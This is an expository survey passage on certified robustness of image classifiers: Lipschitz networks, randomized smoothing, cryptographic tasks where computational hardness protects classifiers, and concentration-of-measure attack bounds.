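Checking inputs as they arrive, as in the Counter-Attack defence described earlier, reverses the asymmetry between attacker and defender. Running the check exactly is NP-hard, but evading it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for an attacker whose budget is larger than the check's search radius. However, it protects only by refusing to answer, so a classifier that must always output a label can't use it.

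### Certificates from limited sensitivity

Faster certification methods leave some robust inputs uncertified. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes networks designed so that small changes to the input have only small effects. Such a network computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. A number *L* is a Lipschitz constant of the network if moving any input by an ℓ2 distance *r* moves the list of scores by at most *Lr*.

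The difference between any two scores can then change by at most √2·*Lr*. If the highest score exceeds the next by a margin *M*, the label is constant within a radius of

*M* / (√2·*L*).

With *L* = 1 and top two scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the certified radius is 0.7/1.41, or about 0.49. Computing it takes a single run of the network, which always outputs a label, even if the radius is tiny.

A large margin alone guarantees little robustness. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues measured a margin of 10.2 for an ordinary network, but changing the image by about 0.07 eliminated it. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. Designers usually achieve this constant by limiting each layer's constant to 1, because the whole network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants.

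### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing produces certificates for any classifier, including networks far too large for exact verification. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) constructs a smoothed classifier *g* from a base classifier *f*. Given an image *x*, *g* outputs the label that *f* is most likely to give when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel.

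Suppose *f* gives the most likely label with probability at least *p*, where *p* is above one half. Then *g* outputs the same label for every image within an ℓ2 radius of

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. For σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker with this budget could change one value by 163/255, or a thousand values by about 5/255 each.

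The proof considers the worst base classifier consistent with *p*. Suppose the attacker moves the image by a distance *r* in some direction. The noisy copies move with it, and the question is how many of them can end up with another label. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. The probability of the original label then falls to

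Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ).

In the example, the bound falls from 90% to 75% for a change of 0.3, and to 53% for a change of 0.6. At 0.64 it reaches 50%, and the classifier can output another label. The bound is tight because *p* alone is not enough to guarantee a larger radius.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by running *f* on many noisy copies of the image and counting the labels as votes. To certify an image, they use 100 votes to guess the most likely label and 100,000 new ones to find a lower bound on its probability. If 90,300 of these new votes are for "stop", the lower bound is about 0.90. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. The chance of issuing a false certificate is at most 0.1%.

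Labelling an image without certifying it takes fewer votes. The procedure compares the vote counts of the two most common labels and abstains if the difference could be due to chance. With 100 votes split between two labels and an allowed error of 0.1%, it returns a label only if the split is at least 67 to 33. On ordinary ImageNet images with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that it abstained 12% of the time with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

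### What if the vote is close and the system must answer?

The smoothed classifier *g* has a label for essentially every image. Abstentions occur only because a limited number of votes may not be enough to determine that label. A system that must answer can output the label with the most votes, but it loses the guarantee that this is almost certainly *g*'s label.

An attacker can exploit this even within the certified radius. In the example, a change of 0.6 may leave the original label with a probability of only 53%. The table shows what then happens if there are two labels and the system breaks ties at random:

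| Votes | Chance of abstaining, if allowed | Chance of a wrong label, if it must answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Over 99% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 2% |
| 10,000 | Under 0.1% | Almost zero |

More votes solve the problem but take time. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for 100 votes on an ImageNet image, so 10,000 would take about 15 seconds on the same hardware, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 200 metres.

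The other solution is to rely on a smaller radius. With 100 votes, the system that must answer gives the original label at least 99.9% of the time for changes up to about 0.45. The procedure that can abstain reaches that rate only for changes up to about 0.22, but it almost never gives a wrong label for changes up to 0.64. Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off for refusals near the boundary.

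### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the following results for networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, with all budgets measured in the ℓ2 norm.

| Images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
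|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% | Not reported | Not reported |

The CIFAR networks also used synthetic training images. These accuracies are not directly comparable with the record of about 74% for CIFAR-10 under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, because the budgets are very different. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 size of 443/255, about four times the largest budget in the table. An ℓ2 certificate of 36/255 doesn't even cover a change of one step, 1/255, to every value.

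On ImageNet, smoothing has long provided larger certificates. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of a sample of 500 images at a radius of 0.5, and 37% at a radius of 1. Hu and colleagues' best network reaches 41.2% at a radius of only 0.14 (36/255). A version trained for larger changes reaches 22.4% at a radius of 1, up from 14.2% for the previous best network of this type.

Smoothing adds noise as well as computing time. Developers now often remove much of the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before running the base classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that errors in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise reduce accuracy, and that training the classifier to tolerate these errors gives the best certified results so far. The loss of accuracy can still be large. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*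 (2025), smoothing a base classifier with 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet reduces its accuracy on clean images to 70%, 60% and 48% at three noise levels.

### How certain is a certificate?

Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because up to 0.1% of its certificates may be false, and that lowering this rate takes many more votes. The claim about votes seems overstated. If all 100,000 votes agree, the certified radius is 3.8σ when the allowed probability of a false certificate is 0.1%, and still 3.5σ when it is one in a billion. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to this probability.

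Certificates without random votes can be false too, because a theorem about exact numbers may not hold for a program that rounds them. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in the reference program for a certification method called GloRo. In one demonstration, the program certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on a larger share of the test images. A common way of estimating Lipschitz constants also approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues add that Hu and colleagues' networks use low-precision arithmetic in training, so the networks' guarantee depends on rounding errors throughout the process.

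### Does certified robustness make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security. A certificate guarantees a minimum distance from the received image to the nearest image that the classifier would label differently. It doesn't show whether the current label is right or whether an attacker has already changed the image. Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a "30" sign by 0.6 and the classifier now labels it "80". If the new picture is 0.3 from the decision boundary, the classifier can issue a valid certificate of 0.3 for the wrong label.

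This objection is much weaker if the certified radius is at least as large as the attacker's budget. The original image then lies within the certified radius of the altered one, so both must get the same label, and that label is wrong only if the classifier would have mislabelled the original too. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant when the attacker's budget is known and the certificate covers it. But the budget may be unknown, and a change such as rotating the image can exceed every radius in the table above while leaving the sign easy to read.

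Brau and colleagues favour certificates but agree that certificates don't establish that a label is correct, as the altered MNIST digits showed earlier. Certifying correctness would require knowing the true label when the input arrives, which would make the classifier unnecessary. Certified accuracy partly addresses this objection because it counts a certified image only if its label is correct, but it is an average over test images and doesn't show whether the label of a new image is right.

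Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers. A certificate proves that no attack exists within the certified radius, so attackers can search only outside it, which can make attacks there easier to find. Publishing certificates may therefore reduce computational robustness, even though information-theoretic robustness is unchanged. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

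Some researchers consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable signal that current methods give an operator, but a classifier that must always output a label can't respond to that signal by abstaining.

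## Can a classifier that must answer be protected by attacks being hard to compute?

A classifier that must answer can be protected this way on some specially built tasks. Garg and colleagues used digital signatures to construct classifiers that are safe from attackers with limited computing power but not from those with unlimited power. One of these classifiers refuses inputs with invalid signatures, and another always answers. However, the task they built for the one that always answers also has a better classifier that no attacker can fool, so that task doesn't need protection that relies on attacks being hard to compute. Combining the same components differently gives a task that does need this protection.

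### One-way functions and signatures

A one-way function *f* is quick to compute, but a polynomial-time algorithm given only f(s), for a random string *s*, has a negligible chance of finding any string with that output. Multiplication seems to behave this way, since a computer can quickly multiply two large primes but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. A one-way permutation is a one-way function that also maps the strings of each length one-to-one onto the strings of that length, so only *s* has the output f(s).

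Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Such a proof would show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Whether P = NP was still an open question in late November 2026. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, warn that everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets would be at risk if AI solved it. That risk would follow only from a proof that P = NP that led to a practical algorithm.

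A digital signature scheme uses a secret key to sign messages and a matching public key to check the signatures. The scheme is secure if a polynomial-time attacker who knows the public key and has seen a signature on one message can't produce a valid signature on a different message.

A one-way function *f* is enough to sign a single bit. In Leslie Lamport's scheme, the signer draws two random secrets, s₀ and s₁, and publishes f(s₀) and f(s₁). The signer then reveals s₀ to sign 0 or s₁ to sign 1. Anyone can check the signature by applying *f* to the revealed secret and comparing the result with the published value. Someone who has seen only s₀ would have to invert *f* to forge a signature on 1. For longer messages, the signer uses a separate pair of secrets for each bit.

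### Signing the input

Garg and colleagues start with any classification task and any classifier *h* for it that has a low ordinary risk α but is vulnerable to attack. They generate the inputs of a new task as follows:

1. Draw an input *x* with label *y* from the original task.
2. Generate a new pair of keys and sign *x* with the secret key.
3. Encode the public key with an error-correcting code.
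4. Output *x*, the signature and the encoded key, with the same label *y*.

The new classifier decodes the public key and checks the signature. It outputs h(x) if the signature is valid and ⊥ if it isn't.

Using one pair of keys for all inputs would be simpler, but then someone would have to give the learner the public key, and a learning task is supposed to supply only examples. Nobody without the secret key could generate new examples either. Using new keys for each input solves both problems, but it could let an attacker replace the public key with their own and then sign whatever they liked. The error-correcting code prevents this because replacing the encoded key would require changing more of the input than the attacker is allowed to change.

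Suppose *x* is a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, or 400 bits. The signature has 500 bits, and the public key is encoded as a 10,000-bit codeword in which the decoder can correct up to 1,000 changed bits. An attacker who may change 1,000 bits in total can replace the entire image and signature, but the classifier will still recover the original key.

The classifier can then output a wrong label in only two ways. If the attacker leaves the image unchanged, *h* must have mislabelled it, which happens with probability α. If the attacker changes the image, they must forge a valid signature on the new image under the original key, which a polynomial-time attacker has only a negligible chance of doing. The risk against such attackers is therefore at most α plus a negligible term.

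An attacker with unlimited computing power can try all 2⁵⁰⁰ possible signatures until one is valid. If changing 20 pixels is enough to fool *h* on 40% of images, changing at most 520 bits fools the new classifier on at least 40%. Shorter signatures let this attacker succeed with fewer changes, so Garg and colleagues use signatures whose length grows only as a power of the logarithm of the key's length. Such signatures are known to exist if some one-way functions take exponential time to invert.

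### What happens if the classifier can't refuse?

The proof counts every refusal of an altered input as safe. If the classifier must answer, the attacker can destroy the signature instead of forging one.

In the example, the attacker can overwrite the image and the signature with zeros, which takes at most 900 changes and no computation. This leaves only the public key, which was drawn independently of the label. If the task has two equally common labels, every classifier that must answer is then wrong half the time, whatever rule it follows when the signature is invalid.

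With smaller budgets, the damage depends on what the classifier outputs when the signature is invalid. If it outputs h(x), the attacker can change the image as though it had never been signed. If it outputs a fixed label, the attacker can make it mislabel every input from the other classes just by destroying the signature.

The copying rule from earlier does better, at least for very small budgets. It searches for a nearby input with a valid signature and outputs the label that *h* gives to its image. That image is almost certainly the original, because finding any other would mean forging a signature. But this works only if the search is feasible. Undoing three changes among the 900 bits of image and signature takes about 120 million trials, and undoing 20 takes more than 10⁴⁰.

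### A classifier that never refuses

For classifiers that must answer, Garg and colleagues designed a task in which the label depends on whether a signature is valid. Each input contains a string *x* and a public key, each encoded with an error-correcting code, and *n* copies of a string σ. The labels 0 and 1 are equally common. If the label is 1, σ is a valid signature on *x*, and if it is 0, σ is a random string that is not.

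The classifier decodes *x* and the key, then checks all *n* copies. It outputs 1 if at least one copy is a valid signature and 0 otherwise. It makes no errors when there is no attacker.

Suppose *n* is 10,000 and σ has 500 bits. The encoded *x* and the encoded key take 10,000 bits each, and the copies take 5 million. The attacker may again change 1,000 bits, so the classifier always recovers *x* and the key.

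If the label is 1, no attacker can succeed. They would have to spoil all 10,000 valid signatures, which would take at least 10,000 bit changes.

If the label is 0, the attacker needs to turn only one copy into a valid signature on *x*. The input contains no valid signature to start from, so this again requires a forgery. To prove it, suppose some polynomial-time attacker often succeeded. A forger could then use this attacker to sign a message under a public key whose secret key they don't have:

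1. Choose an *x* from the task, and encode *x* and the public key.
2. Pick a random string that isn't a valid signature on *x*, and add 10,000 copies of it. The result looks exactly like an ordinary input with label 0.
3. Run the attacker on this input. If the attacker wants to query the classifier or draw more examples, the forger can provide both, since they involve no secrets.
4. Check all 10,000 strings in the attacker's output, and return any that is a valid signature on *x*.

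The forger would succeed as often as the attacker. If the signature scheme is secure, the risk against polynomial-time attackers is therefore negligible.

An attacker with unlimited computing power can try every 500-bit string until one is a valid signature, then write it over one of the copies, which takes at most 500 changes. This attack works on every input with label 0 and on none with label 1, so the robust risk is exactly one half, the same as tossing a coin.

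### Majority voting removes the gap

This classifier has a robust risk of one half because a single copy can determine its output, even if the other 9,999 indicate the other label.

Suppose a classifier first takes a majority vote among the copies for each of the 500 bits, then checks the resulting string once. All the copies were identical before the attack, so an attacker has to change about 5,000 of them in the same position to change even one bit of the result. An attacker who can make only 1,000 changes can't do this, so the classifier always recovers the original σ and outputs the right label, whatever the attacker's computing power.

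This holds for every budget that the theorem allows. The decoder has to recover a long public key from *n* bits, and no binary code can do this reliably once a quarter of the bits have changed. The budget is therefore below *n*/4, while changing a majority takes at least *n*/2 changes.

The gap between the two kinds of attacker is therefore a property of the classifier, not of the task. The theorem doesn't imply otherwise, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier with information-theoretic robustness might exist for the same task. They point out that this is hard to rule out in natural settings such as image classification, where human judgment is itself a robust classifier.

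Gluch and colleagues instead summarize the work as showing that the classifiers withstand polynomial-time attackers "although no classifier is robust against unbounded ones". The second claim is wrong for the task with repeated signatures, because the majority classifier is robust against both kinds of attacker.

The summary does fit the task with signed images, provided the budget covers the whole image and its signature. An attacker with unlimited computing power can then replace the image with a genuine one from the other class and sign it correctly. A classifier that labels ordinary inputs correctly must give this input the other label, even if it can refuse to answer, because the input is itself ordinary. With two equally common labels, no classifier can have a risk below one half under this attack. But the attack succeeds only under the corrupted-instance definition. Under the error-region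 definition, the classifier is right, because the altered input belongs to the other class.

Garg and colleagues also prove a weaker claim about what classifiers learners can find for a task. Under cryptographic assumptions, there are tasks for which every polynomial-time learner produces a classifier that an attacker with unlimited computing power almost always fools. Signing the inputs of such a task gives a new task with the same weakness, but on the new task a classifier that can refuse to answer is safe from polynomial-time attackers.

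### List decoding

To build a task where a classifier that must answer is protected by attacks being hard to compute, we need a way to read a badly damaged codeword. Ordinary decoding is reliable only for fewer than *D*/2 changes, where *D* is the smallest distance between two codewords.

List decoding can handle more changes. The decoder outputs every message whose codeword is within a chosen distance of the received string. The original message is always on this list if the number of changes is within that distance. For good codes, the list stays short even when the distance is well beyond *D*/2. The receiver then needs some other way to tell which message on the list is the right one.

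*Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise* (Micali, Peikert and colleagues, 2005) proposed using a digital signature for this. The example below applies the idea to classification, using Lamport's scheme for signing a single bit.

The example needs a code whose codewords are all about equally far apart. We can build one that turns a secret of 100 bits into a codeword of *n* = 1,024,000 bits, in two steps:

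- A Reed–Solomon code splits the secret into ten numbers of ten bits each. It uses these as the coefficients of a polynomial, in a finite number system with 1,024 elements, and records the polynomial's value at 1,000 points. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than nine points, so two different secrets give different values at 991 or more.
- A Hadamard code replaces each of the 1,000 values with a string of 1,024 bits. The strings for any two different values differ in exactly half their bits.

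Any two codewords therefore differ in between 0.495*n* and 0.5*n* bits. An ordinary decoder can correct just under 0.25*n* changes, but codes of this type have efficient list decoders that can handle up to about 0.45*n* changes.

### A task that needs hard computation

Let *f* be a one-way permutation on strings of 100 bits. Each input of the task is generated as follows:

1. Draw two different random secrets, s₀ and s₁, and a label *y* that is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
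2. Encode f(s₀) and f(s₁) together in 2*n* bits, using a code that can correct 0.4*n* changes.
3. Encode the secret that matches the label (s₀ if *y* is 0, s₁ if *y* is 1) in *n* bits with the code described above.
4. Output both codewords.

The input thus contains a public key and a signature on its own label. The other secret appears only as its output under *f*. The attacker may change 0.4*n* bits, about 410,000 out of 3 million. Turning one genuine input into another with the same public key and the other label would take at least 0.495*n* changes, which is more than the attacker is allowed.

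Against an attacker with unlimited computing power, a classifier that must answer has a robust risk of at least one half, which is no better than always outputting 0. For any two secrets, there is one input with label 0 and one with label 1, and both are equally likely. They share the same first part, and their second parts differ in at most 0.5*n* bits. An attacker can turn either input into the same midpoint by changing half of the differing bits, which is at most 0.25*n*. The classifier has to output some label at the midpoint, and that label is wrong for one of the two inputs.

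The attacker needs both secrets to compute the midpoint. The input reveals one, but the attacker must invert *f* to find the other, for instance by trying all 2¹⁰⁰ strings.

**Polynomial-time attackers against a classifier that must answer.** Consider a classifier that works like this:

1. Correct the errors in the first part and read f(s₀) and f(s₁).
2. List every secret whose codeword is within 0.4*n* of the second part.
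3. Apply *f* to each secret on the list. If one of them gives f(s₁) and none gives f(s₀), output 1. Otherwise output 0.

On a clean input, the other secret's codeword is at least 0.495*n away, so only the right secret passes the check and the label is correct. After an attack within the budget, the right secret is still on the list, so the label can be wrong only if the other secret is on the list too.

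An attacker who achieved this could be used to invert *f*. Suppose someone knows only f(s) and wants to find *s*. They draw a different secret and a label, then build an input that uses f(s) as the value for the other label. They can do this without knowing *s*, because the input never contains the codeword of *s*. They then give the input to the attacker and run the list decoder on the result. Whenever the attacker has fooled the classifier, *s* is on the list, and they can identify it by applying *f* to each entry. Since no polynomial-time algorithm can invert *f* with more than negligible probability, the classifier's risk is also negligible.

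**Classifiers that can refuse.** An abstaining classifier can correct the first part in the same way and refuse to answer unless the second part is exactly the codeword of s₀ or s₁. To get a wrong label, an attacker would have to turn one of these codewords into the other, which takes at least 0.495*n* changes. This exceeds the attacker's budget, however much computing power they have.

The table shows the lowest risk any classifier can achieve in each of the three tasks, leaving out negligible terms. The column for signed images applies when there are two equally common labels and the budget covers both the image and its signature.

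| Classifier | Attacker's computing power | Signed images | Repeated signatures | Two secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May refuse | Polynomial time | At most α | 0 | 0 |
| May refuse | Unlimited | At least 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Must answer | Polynomial time | At least 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Must answer | Unlimited | At least 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

In the task with two secrets, a designer can therefore protect a classifier by letting it refuse to answer, which requires no assumption about the attacker's computing power. If the classifier must answer, it is safe only when *f* is hard to invert.

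Limiting attackers to polynomial time helps this classifier almost as much as letting it refuse to answer would. Against attackers with unlimited computation, a classifier that must answer can withstand just under 0.25*n* changes, and one that can refuse can withstand just under 0.495*n*, about twice as many. Against polynomial-time attackers, the classifier that must answer can withstand about 0.45*n*. It can't get past 0.5*n*, because an attacker with that budget can overwrite the second part with zeros, which removes all information about the label.

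The permutation makes the example easier to follow, but an ordinary one-way function would also work, because the proof requires only that nobody can find any string with the same output as the missing secret.

### Codes against noise with limited computing power

In coding theory, the attacker is a noisy channel that changes some of the transmitted symbols. Richard Lipton suggested in 1994 that the channel should be limited to polynomial time, since a computer could presumably simulate any real source of errors efficiently. Early codes for such channels required the sender and receiver to share a secret. Micali and colleagues required only that the receiver have the sender's public key, which may also be available to the channel.

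Their sender adds a counter to each message, signs both, and encodes the message, counter and signature together. The receiver list-decodes the damaged string, discards every entry without a valid signature, and outputs the remaining message with the highest counter. The counter is necessary because the channel could damage a codeword so that an old message, with its valid signature, also appears on the list. Micali and colleagues found that encoding the message and the signature separately gives no overall improvement.

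If one-way functions exist, this method recovers the right message for any fraction of flipped bits below one half. Against a channel with unlimited computing power, a binary code can't guarantee recovery when more than a quarter of the bits are flipped, unless the codewords are exponentially longer than the messages. This limit comes from the same midpoint attack as in the task with two secrets. Among any 2*n* + 1 strings of *n* bits, at least two differ in fewer than *n*/2 positions, so some string is within about *n*/4 flips of both and could have come from either.

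Micali and colleagues also prove that their method needs all of its main assumptions. If the channel has unlimited computing power, or knows everything the sender knows, or if neither the sender nor the receiver keeps track of earlier messages, then midpoint attacks succeed with non-negligible probability at any error rate above one quarter. The task with two secrets doesn't need a counter because every input includes its own public key, in a code that the attacker can't overcome.

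More recent codes don't require the receiver to know a key in advance. In *Detecting and Correcting Computationally Bounded Errors*, Silbak and Wichs construct such codes for both detecting and correcting errors. They measure a code's efficiency by its rate, the length of the message divided by the length of the codeword. Against a channel with unlimited computing power, a code of rate *R* can detect errors in at most a fraction 1 − *R* of the codeword's symbols and correct errors in at most half that fraction.

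Their encoder picks a random seed and uses it to compute a short hash of the message, a summary that is hard to match with a different message. It encodes the seed and the hash in a code that survives the errors, and spreads them over the whole codeword. To correct errors, the receiver list-decodes the message and outputs the candidate that matches the hash. If one-way functions exist and the symbols come from a large enough alphabet, this corrects a share of errors close to 1 − *R* at rate *R*, up to one half. At a rate of 0.6, it corrects almost 40% of errors, compared with at most 20% against a channel with unlimited computing power. For detection, the rate and the share of detectable errors can both be close to 1.

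The same receiver can correct error rates of up to 10% and still avoid wrong messages at rates of up to almost 90%, or correct up to 40% and avoid wrong messages up to almost 60%. The two limits add up to nearly 100%, the same trade-off as for classifiers that refuse inputs near a decision boundary.

Silbak and Wichs prove that any code of this type that beats the limits for channels with unlimited computing power could be used to build a one-way function, so their codes rest on the weakest possible assumption. The results don't cover codewords made of single bits, which the task with two secrets uses. A separate paper, *Binary Codes for Error Detection and Correction in a Computationally Bounded World* (Silbak and Wichs, 2025), studies binary codes whose sender and receiver share a public random seed.

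### How artificial are these tasks?

In all three tasks, whoever generates an input uses a secret that the attacker never sees. In the signed tasks, the secret is the key that could sign another message, and in the task with two secrets, it is the secret for the other label. Ordinary photographs involve no such secret unless a camera signs them. An attacker who wants a classifier to confuse a "30" sign with an "80" sign can easily get pictures of both. If attacks on natural images are ever hard to compute, the difficulty will probably have to come from the classifier rather than the images.

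The labels are also unlike those in ordinary machine learning. A classifier for the task with two secrets has to run a particular decoder and a particular one-way function, both of which its designer must know in advance, rather than recognize a pattern shared by the inputs of a class.

Garg and colleagues anticipate the objection that their tasks are ad hoc. They reply that nobody previously had provable evidence that computational hardness could make classifiers more robust. They also argue that the result may extend to more natural tasks, since the number of ways to alter an input grows exponentially with its length, and in cryptography such growth often leaves a large gap between attackers with limited and unlimited computing power.

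The first reply is fair, but the argument about numbers is weak, because a search through exponentially many candidates can still be easy if something guides it. A neural network's gradient often guides an attacker, whereas someone trying to forge a secure signature can't tell whether they are getting closer. Fast attacks came close to the exact optimum in Marro and Lombardi's experiments. Garg and colleagues themselves leave open whether computational robustness is achievable for natural problems such as image classification.

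This protection also depends on the metric. In all three tasks, the budget limits how many bits the attacker can change, whereas most tests on images use an ℓ∞ budget. Suppose we store each bit of the task with two secrets as a black or white pixel. If the ℓ∞ budget is less than half the brightness range, the attacker can't change any bit, because the classifier can still tell dark pixels from light ones. If it is half the range, the attacker can erase the whole input by turning every pixel the same grey. So in this version there is no ℓ∞ budget at which successful attacks exist but are hard to find.

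## When do attackers with limited computing power succeed anyway?

The tasks in the previous section are built from codewords, whose bits depend strongly on one another. If an input's bits are independent, almost every input is close to one that the classifier gets wrong, and a polynomial-time attacker can usually find it.

### Why errors are close to almost every input

Suppose the inputs are strings of 10,000 fair coin flips, and a classifier mislabels exactly the strings with at most 4,884 ones, which make up about 1% of all strings. The number of ones averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so an attacker can make the classifier mislabel a typical string by changing 116 ones to zeros. Since 99% of strings have at most 5,116 ones, 232 changes are enough for nearly all of them. By comparison, two random strings differ in about 5,000 positions.

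The same happens for every other set of errors, because of a property called concentration of measure. In a space with this property, any set of non-negligible probability lies close to almost every point. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) apply this property to the set of inputs a classifier gets wrong.

Suppose an input *x* consists of *n* independent bits and the classifier errs with probability ε. Let D(*x*) be the smallest number of bit flips that turns *x* into a misclassified input. Flipping one bit changes D by at most 1, so by McDiarmid's inequality, D exceeds its mean by *t* or more with probability at most e^(−2*t*²/*n*). The same bound applies to the probability that D falls below its mean by *t* or more.

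- D is zero on the errors, so it falls below its mean *m* by the full amount *m* with probability at least ε. This is possible only if *m* is at most √(n/2 · ln(1/ε)).
- D exceeds its mean by √(n/2 · ln(1/δ)) or more with probability at most δ.

All but a share δ of inputs therefore lie within

√(n/2 · ln(1/ε)) + √(n/2 · ln(1/δ))

flips of an error. With 10,000 bits, 1% error and δ = 1%, each term is about 152, so about 304 flips suffice for 99% of inputs. That is 3% of the bits. For a million bits it is only 0.3%, because the bound grows with the square root of *n*. The bits need not be fair, and each coordinate may be a number or a longer block instead of a bit, as long as the coordinates are independent.

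This result uses the error-region definition, which compares the output with the changed input's true label, and the flips may change that label. If two classes are equally common, setting ε to one half in the formula shows that at least 98% of inputs lie within 211 flips of an input from the other class. Under the corrupted-instance definition, which keeps the original label, even a perfect classifier would therefore have a robust risk of at least 98% when the attacker can make up to 211 flips.

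### What refusing changes

For an abstaining classifier, the relevant set contains only the inputs it labels wrongly, not those it refuses. Suppose refusals make wrong labels 10,000 times rarer, cutting their probability from 1% to one in a million. The first term of the bound rises from 152 to 263, and the total rises by only about a third, from 304 to about 415 flips.

To raise the bound to 1,000 flips, the classifier's probability of giving a wrong label would have to be below 10⁻⁶². The bound disappears only if the classifier never mislabels a natural input, which a classifier that must always answer can achieve only by labeling every natural input correctly. A classifier that can refuse might avoid mislabeling by refusing whenever it is uncertain, but it would then refuse many clean inputs.

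### How a fast attack chooses its changes

The bound shows that an error is nearby but not where it is, and random flips are unlikely to find it. In the coin-flip example, 304 random flips typically change the number of ones by about 17, but a typical string needs a change of 116. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, prove that for some error sets, attackers need exponentially many queries if they test only inputs within the budget or choose all their queries in advance.

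Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, gave the first polynomial-time attack. It goes through the bits in order and keeps track of the chance that the string will end up as an error if the remaining bits are random. To estimate this chance, the attacker completes the string at random many times and compares the classifier's labels with the true ones. For each bit, the attack follows three rules:

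1. If one value of the bit would raise the chance by at least τ, use that value.
2. Otherwise, if the bit's actual value would lower the chance by at least τ, replace it.
3. Otherwise, keep the bit.

Each change raises the chance of success by at least τ compared with drawing the bit at random, so the attack can't make very many changes. Each bit it keeps shifts that chance by less than τ, and these small shifts mostly cancel out. With τ of order 1/√n, the attack makes at most (2/ε)√(n ln(2/δ)) changes on average.

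For 10,000 bits and δ = 1%, the bound is 921 changes if the classifier is wrong half the time. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the bound is about 46,000 changes, which is more than the number of bits. The bound is weak in this case because the chance of error starts so low that a few small drops can take it to zero.

Etesami and colleagues fixed this by using relative changes. Their attack acts on a bit if it can multiply the chance by at least e^λ, or if the bit's actual value would divide the chance by at least that much. The chance then never falls to zero in a single step. To become an error, the string needs the logarithm of the chance to rise from ln ε to 0. Each change improves the logarithm by at least λ, and the randomness of the other bits lowers it by at most λ²/2 per bit on average. Hence

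λ × (average number of changes) ≤ ln(1/ε) + nλ²/2.

The best choice of λ gives an average of at most √(2n ln(1/ε)) changes, or about 304 for 10,000 bits and 1% error. This matches the earlier figure because δ was also 1%. Some inputs need more changes, but the proof implies that allowing about 607 is enough for 99% of inputs, which is twice the distance within which an error is known to exist.

In the coin-flip example, λ is about 3%. The first bit changes the chance by only about 2.7%, so the attack doesn't modify that bit. If the early bits include so many ones that the chance drops to about 0.3%, each further bit changes it by more than 3%, and the attack starts turning ones into zeros.

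Estimating a very small chance takes many random completions, so the attack stops if the chance falls below a set minimum. Its running time is polynomial in *n*, 1/ε and 1/δ, so rare errors slow it down. If refusals reduce wrong labels to one in a million, the average number of changes rises from 304 to at most 526, but each estimate needs at least millions of completions.

If a classifier mislabeled inputs with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, 99% of inputs would still be within about 740 bit flips of a mislabeled one, but this attack could never finish. So a classifier whose errors are extremely rare might be computationally robust even when the bits are independent. No test could confirm an error rate that low, so it would have to be proved.

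### Which distributions and metrics does this cover?

The attack needs only the classifier's labels, the true labels and a supply of random inputs, so it works against any classifier. The table shows how the distances grow with the number of coordinates *n*, for fixed ε and δ.

| Inputs | Metric | An error exists within | A fast attack finds one within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coordinates | Number of coordinates changed | √n | √n |
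| Independent Gaussian coordinates | ℓ1 (sum of all changes) | √n | √n |
| Independent Gaussian coordinates | ℓ2 | A constant | n^(1/4), times logarithmic factors |
| Random points on a sphere of radius 1 | ℓ2 | 1/√n | n^(−1/4), times logarithmic factors |

Etesami and colleagues obtained the ℓ1 result by converting each Gaussian coordinate into a string of *n* bits with a matching number of ones, attacking the bits, and converting back. For the ℓ2 results, they acknowledge that errors exist much closer than the distance their attack guarantees. With 10,000 Gaussian coordinates of variance 1, an input has a length of about 100. If 1% of inputs are errors, 99% of inputs lie within about 4.7 of one. The attack guarantees a distance of order 10, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. These results leave open whether a fast attacker can always find the closer errors.

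None of these results covers an ℓ∞ budget.

### Why images are not covered

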